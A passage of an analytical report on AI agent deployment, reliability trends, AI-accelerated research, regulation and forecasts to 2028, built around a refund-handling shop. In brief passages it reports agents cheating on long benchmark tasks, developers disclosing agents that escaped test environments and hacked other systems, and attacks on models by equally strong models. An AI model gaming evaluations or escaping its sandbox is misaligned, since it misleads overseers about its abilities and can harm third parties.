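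Lorica looked at deployments in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers and found that much of the work had little to do with AI. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to help fans. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, had maintained a catalogue of its teams and software for years and built its assistant on that. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. They are also success stories, so they don't show whether other companies failed because they hadn't done this work.

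The McKinsey survey similarly found that nearly three quarters of the most successful users had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. It is unclear whether redesign caused the success, because successful projects might also give companies the confidence and money to redesign more. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has an interest in concluding that they need to reorganise.

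It is hard to tell whether bad data or an unreliable agent caused an error. For example, an engineer may blame the agent for a wrong refund when the recorded delivery date was wrong, though a better agent might have noticed that the date was before the order. AI can also help clean up the data, and Lorica reports that one company doing this, Lovelace, says it has cut some data preparation from months to days.

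Staff skills also matter, though knowing the job seems to matter more than knowing how to program. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a language model rated how well each user understood the task. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. In sessions that produced code, all the largest occupations had success rates within seven percentage points of software professionals. The ratings of skill and success came from the same transcripts, so a clearly written session might have scored well on both. The results still suggest that a shop would do better to put an experienced refund clerk in charge of its agent than a programmer who has never handled a complaint.

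### Coding, customer service and regulated work

Software comes with compilers and tests, so programmers can often find out within minutes whether an agent's work runs. Of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the only agent free to explore without a fixed plan was one that updated old code. It worked in a sandbox, and its changes had to pass automated tests. Mistakes in code are also relatively easy to undo, so it makes sense that coding agents got autonomy first. The main remaining difficulties are reviewing the agents' work and dealing with the harder failures that tests miss.

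In customer service, a wrong answer reaches someone outside the company straight away, but most cases are small and similar. Lyft, the taxi app, sends sensitive issues such as fraud and safety to people, and lets its agents handle simpler ones without prescribing each step. The staff who review support tickets write the agents' instructions, and engineers check the instructions and supply the tools. A shop could divide its refunds in a similar way. Reliability and fraud both matter here because the savings per case are too small to pay for careful review. Phone agents also have to respond quickly, because customers won't wait while the model produces an answer. The two teams building voice agents in Pan's interviews were still working to match the speed of human conversation.

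In regulated work, it may take months to learn whether the agent was right. The insurance team found out about errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, and it had to pay experts to create test cases because no public data existed. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people are responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for electrical grid planning, and engineers make the decisions.

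In these fields, regulation more plausibly limits how far businesses let agents act alone than whether they use AI at all. In the autumn Census survey, 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the average for all businesses. If a bank must have a person answer for each loan, a more accurate agent can shorten that person's work but can't remove the need for them. Few surveys separate liability from trust or compliance, so it is hard to tell how often liability is the deciding obstacle. It may matter more than its single first place in Pan's ranking implies.

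### Faster tasks and useful output

Even when agents do well on tests and companies adopt them, people may not get more done. In the best-known example, a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, even though AI models were already improving quickly on coding benchmarks.

That result is now out of date. Newer models probably do speed developers up, but METR's follow-up trial couldn't measure by how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so that the average saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial measures a saving of only 17%.

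Many developers also now run several agents at once. Someone who used to finish one task in 60 minutes might run three tasks together and finish them all in 90. A trial that times single tasks would record this as a 50% slowdown, even though the developer gets twice as much done per hour.

Other errors have the opposite effect. METR has also reported that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, would not be merged into the real project. Salman and colleagues point out that people shift towards whatever AI has made easy. If an agent makes charts easy to produce, an analyst may produce ten times as many, but the extra ones may be worth very little.

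Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a larger trial, outside programming. After six months, 400 researchers who received free access to Claude Code had started 14% more projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. They used AI more for cleaning data and checking that their results held up. Six months is short for research, so extra papers may still come. But if coding and data work take 20% of the time a paper needs, an agent that doubles their speed shortens the project by only 10%, and one that does them instantly shortens it by 20%.

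## What is likely to change by the end of 2028?

Most recent forecasts of agents' abilities have been too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By 5 March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks expected to take people more than eight hours. That day, she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure it.

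In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. They came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events).

| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
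| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| First solution by AI of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

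Todd and Cotra made a similar mistake by hedging between the old trend and the faster one that began around 2024. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Some forecasts about deployment were too high. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) points out that Altman's prediction that autonomous AI would enter the workforce in 2025 had not come true by January 2026. None of the questions in the table covers unattended work or resistance to attackers, so the results can't show whether people underestimate progress there too.

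### Extending the time-horizon trend

A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows over *m* months by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. That pace is fast but plausible, because it falls within the range of METR's earlier estimate for the period since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that estimate as 129 days, or 4.2 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 5.2 months. The slowest pace in the table, a doubling every seven months, is the older long-run trend.

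The table projects two estimates of today's 80% horizon forward to the end of 2028. Naam calculated the first, 12 minutes, from OpenAI's data on its own research work. The second, 26.7 hours, is the reconstruction in METR's units that he criticises.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | From 12 minutes | From 26.7 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 20 hours | 2,700 hours |
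| 4.2 months | 51-fold | 10 hours | 1,350 hours |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 2 hours | 290 hours |

The projection depends far more on the starting point than on the growth rate. Switching from one starting estimate to the other changes the projection 133-fold, while a return to seven-month doublings changes it about ninefold.

The calculation assumes that growth continues at a steady pace. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but a curve that will flatten later can look exponential until it does. Small errors in the doubling time also compound, so one that is 10% longer, just outside the range that ErnestScribbler found, would reduce the hundredfold growth to 67-fold.

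It also assumes that progress on METR's tasks carries over to other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This covers only four months at one company, but there is little other evidence from real work. Cheating also inflates the longest measured horizons. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

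A horizon of 2,700 hours might not mean much anyway. Cotra points out that a year-long project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs, whereas several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. In the extreme case, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size if some agents managed the others and kept records. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months.

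### Fewer errors on short jobs

The shop doesn't need an agent that can work for a year. It needs fewer wrong refunds, and these decline much more slowly than the horizon grows. On METR's logistic curve, the failure rate for a task much shorter than the horizon is roughly

(*t* / *T*₅₀)^*β*

For an agent with horizons like those of Claude Opus 4.6, *β* is about 0.56, so each doubling of the horizon removes only about a third of the errors on short tasks.

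If refunds followed the same curve, Opus 4.6 would have got about 84 of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds wrong when it came out in February 2026. By December 2028, 34 months later, the best agents would get about two wrong if the doubling time were 3.6 months, and about 14 if it were seven months.

If each refund handled by an agent saves $5, unattended work would then pay as long as the average mistake cost less than about $2,100 on the fast trend or $360 on the slow one. A wrong $60 refund would usually cost less than either. But even the fast trend falls short of the 99.9% that Rabanser and colleagues consider the minimum for high-stakes work. Both dollar limits would also be too high if agents keep making a small, fixed share of silly errors.

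### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could become faster still if AI speeds up the research behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Its main estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

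METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

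Outsiders can't check this properly. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contributions.

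In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

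If an acceleration came from buying chips faster, it would end when the spending did. Todd raised this possibility in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

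To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose more chips and better software normally contribute half of progress each. If chips keep growing at their old pace, software has to advance three times as fast to double the total. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

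√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates about ten times, because easy ideas run out faster as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. By the same formula, if AI made researchers ten times as productive again without more computing power, software progress would only roughly triple.

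The 3.6-month doubling time already includes some of this acceleration, because the recent horizons come from models that companies built while AI was helping with research. The acceleration is therefore not a reason to shorten the doubling time further.

### Would every limit ease?

Faster research should help most with reliability on tasks that a program can check. Researchers can run an agent thousands of times overnight, find where it is inconsistent and retrain it. Judgment is harder to improve this way, and METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

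Memory within a run should improve, because a program can test whether a rule is still intact after ten rounds of summarizing. Learning between runs takes longer to measure, because it means checking whether an agent gets better over months of work. Developers can simulate some of that experience with long training sessions, but a particular shop's customers are harder to simulate. Even with a better learning method, the shop would still have to delete a customer's data when she asks.

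Security is different because attackers can use the better models too. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by a weaker model but lost in 34% of scenarios to attackers built on Argon itself. If a new model halved the success rate of existing attacks, but attackers doubled it by switching to that model, the shop would be no safer, even though every test with old attacks would show an improvement.

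Defenders have some advantages. A developer has each new model before the public does, so it can attack the model millions of times and repair weaknesses before release. When four Gemini models were used to attack themselves, there was no sign that attackers were gaining an advantage. Security will therefore probably keep improving. But more capable models won't necessarily be more secure, even though they should handle refunds more accurately. Limits in the payment software apply even if an attack on the model succeeds.

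Connecting old databases and writing down unwritten rules may also remain slow. An agent can help, but a retailer's staff still have to agree on what the rules are.

### Chips, prices and withheld models

Agents could also get better without becoming cheap or plentiful. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory-chip capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. According to a November report by Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030 but warns that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit their growth.

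A memory shortage would affect long runs most. The run on the disputed year of charges needed about 147 gigabytes to store keys and values, so 1,000 such runs at once would need about 147 terabytes, while a three-call refund needs very little. Higher prices would matter most for runs that already cost nearly as much as the labour they save. If a refund run cost 50 cents, its price could rise tenfold and still be below the $6.50 of labour it saves, but if it already cost $5, doubling the price would make it cost more than that labour.

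Developers may also withhold their best models. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the strongest internal models can be released safely. If the fast trend continues, a one-year delay in release would leave customers with agents whose time horizons are a tenth as long as those of agents inside the labs. The delay would also keep the strongest models away from attackers, at least until someone else released a comparable one.

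### What the law might change

Legislators and courts have so far focused on the developers of powerful models rather than on shops that use them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October.

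These cases could influence how much care courts and regulators expect from developers, though they won't settle who pays when a customer's agent refunds the wrong person. A developer that fears liability might block more actions by default, which would make its agents safer but less useful.

By the end of 2028, the EU's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, which it treats as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A bank's agent could therefore become accurate enough to work alone just as the law requires more human oversight. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

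Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if it passed in mid-2027, they would not take effect until around the end of 2028.

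Liability could increase deployment as well as reduce it. If the developer had to compensate a customer whose address the refund agent leaked, the shop would be more willing to give the agent access to customer data, but the developer would have more reason to charge for the risk or forbid that use.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows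 development by much.

They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
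| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues have changed their minds quickly. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Even in his version of their model, the speed-up they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. He had earlier pushed his forecast back to the early 2030s, as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes.

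Others reached similar dates that month. Cotra wrote on 6 November that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, although she called this a naive extrapolation. Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this forecast and sees no clear bottleneck. But all of these forecasts rely heavily on data from one company, much of it redacted, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

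Naam argued the opposite on 21 November, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He thinks the gap between such forecasts and real work is growing. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's new open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports, though he gave no date for his doubts.

Forecasters expect everyday work to change much more gradually. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and expected this multiple to rise to 2.5 by March 2027. METR suspects these figures are too high. Todd expects AI to assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, up from 5.7% at the end of 2025. These percentages measure assistance, not work that an agent does alone.

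By the end of 2028, agents will probably be accurate enough to handle refunds and similar short, reversible jobs without review, since even seven-month doublings would be enough in the shop's example. The forecasts about all white-collar work are much less certain because they depend on the fast trend continuing and extending to messy work, where the limited data suggest slower progress. Even if those forecasts come true, many organisations would still need time to connect their systems and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

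### Signs to watch

Some results would be good evidence that a limit is easing, while others are easy to mistake for such evidence.

| Limit | Good evidence of progress | Weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Independent checks of a company's own cases find fewer than one error in 1,000, month after month | A longer 50% time horizon |
| Memory within a run | Agents still follow every rule from the user after ten compactions | A larger context window |
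| Memory between runs | After six months, an agent does better than an identical one with no experience, and its owner can delete a wrong lesson | High scores on questions about old chats |
| Security | Finished products withstand hundreds of attempts by outside testers whose models are as strong as the target | Low success rates for fixed attacks |
| Staying within limits | Several testers with different scenarios find almost no violations, and agents report impossible tasks | A perfect score on the developer's own test |
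| Review | Companies drop human approval and have not restored it a year later | More pilots |

The shop could produce the first kind of evidence itself. If an agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen refunds without an error, the shop can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. At 1,000 refunds a day this takes three days, provided somebody checks every refund against the bank's records. This test would not measure security, because the 3,000 refunds may not include an attacker's email.

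Insurance would be a more general sign, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer offered to cover the refund agent's mistakes and any thefts through hijacking for $200 a day. The shop would still keep most of the $5,000 it saves on labour, and other shops could use the price to estimate their own losses. If the policy covered mistakes but excluded hijacking, the insurer would probably believe it could price the risk from poor reliability but not from poor security. If the insurer paid only for refunds that a clerk had approved, the shop would still have to employ the clerk.
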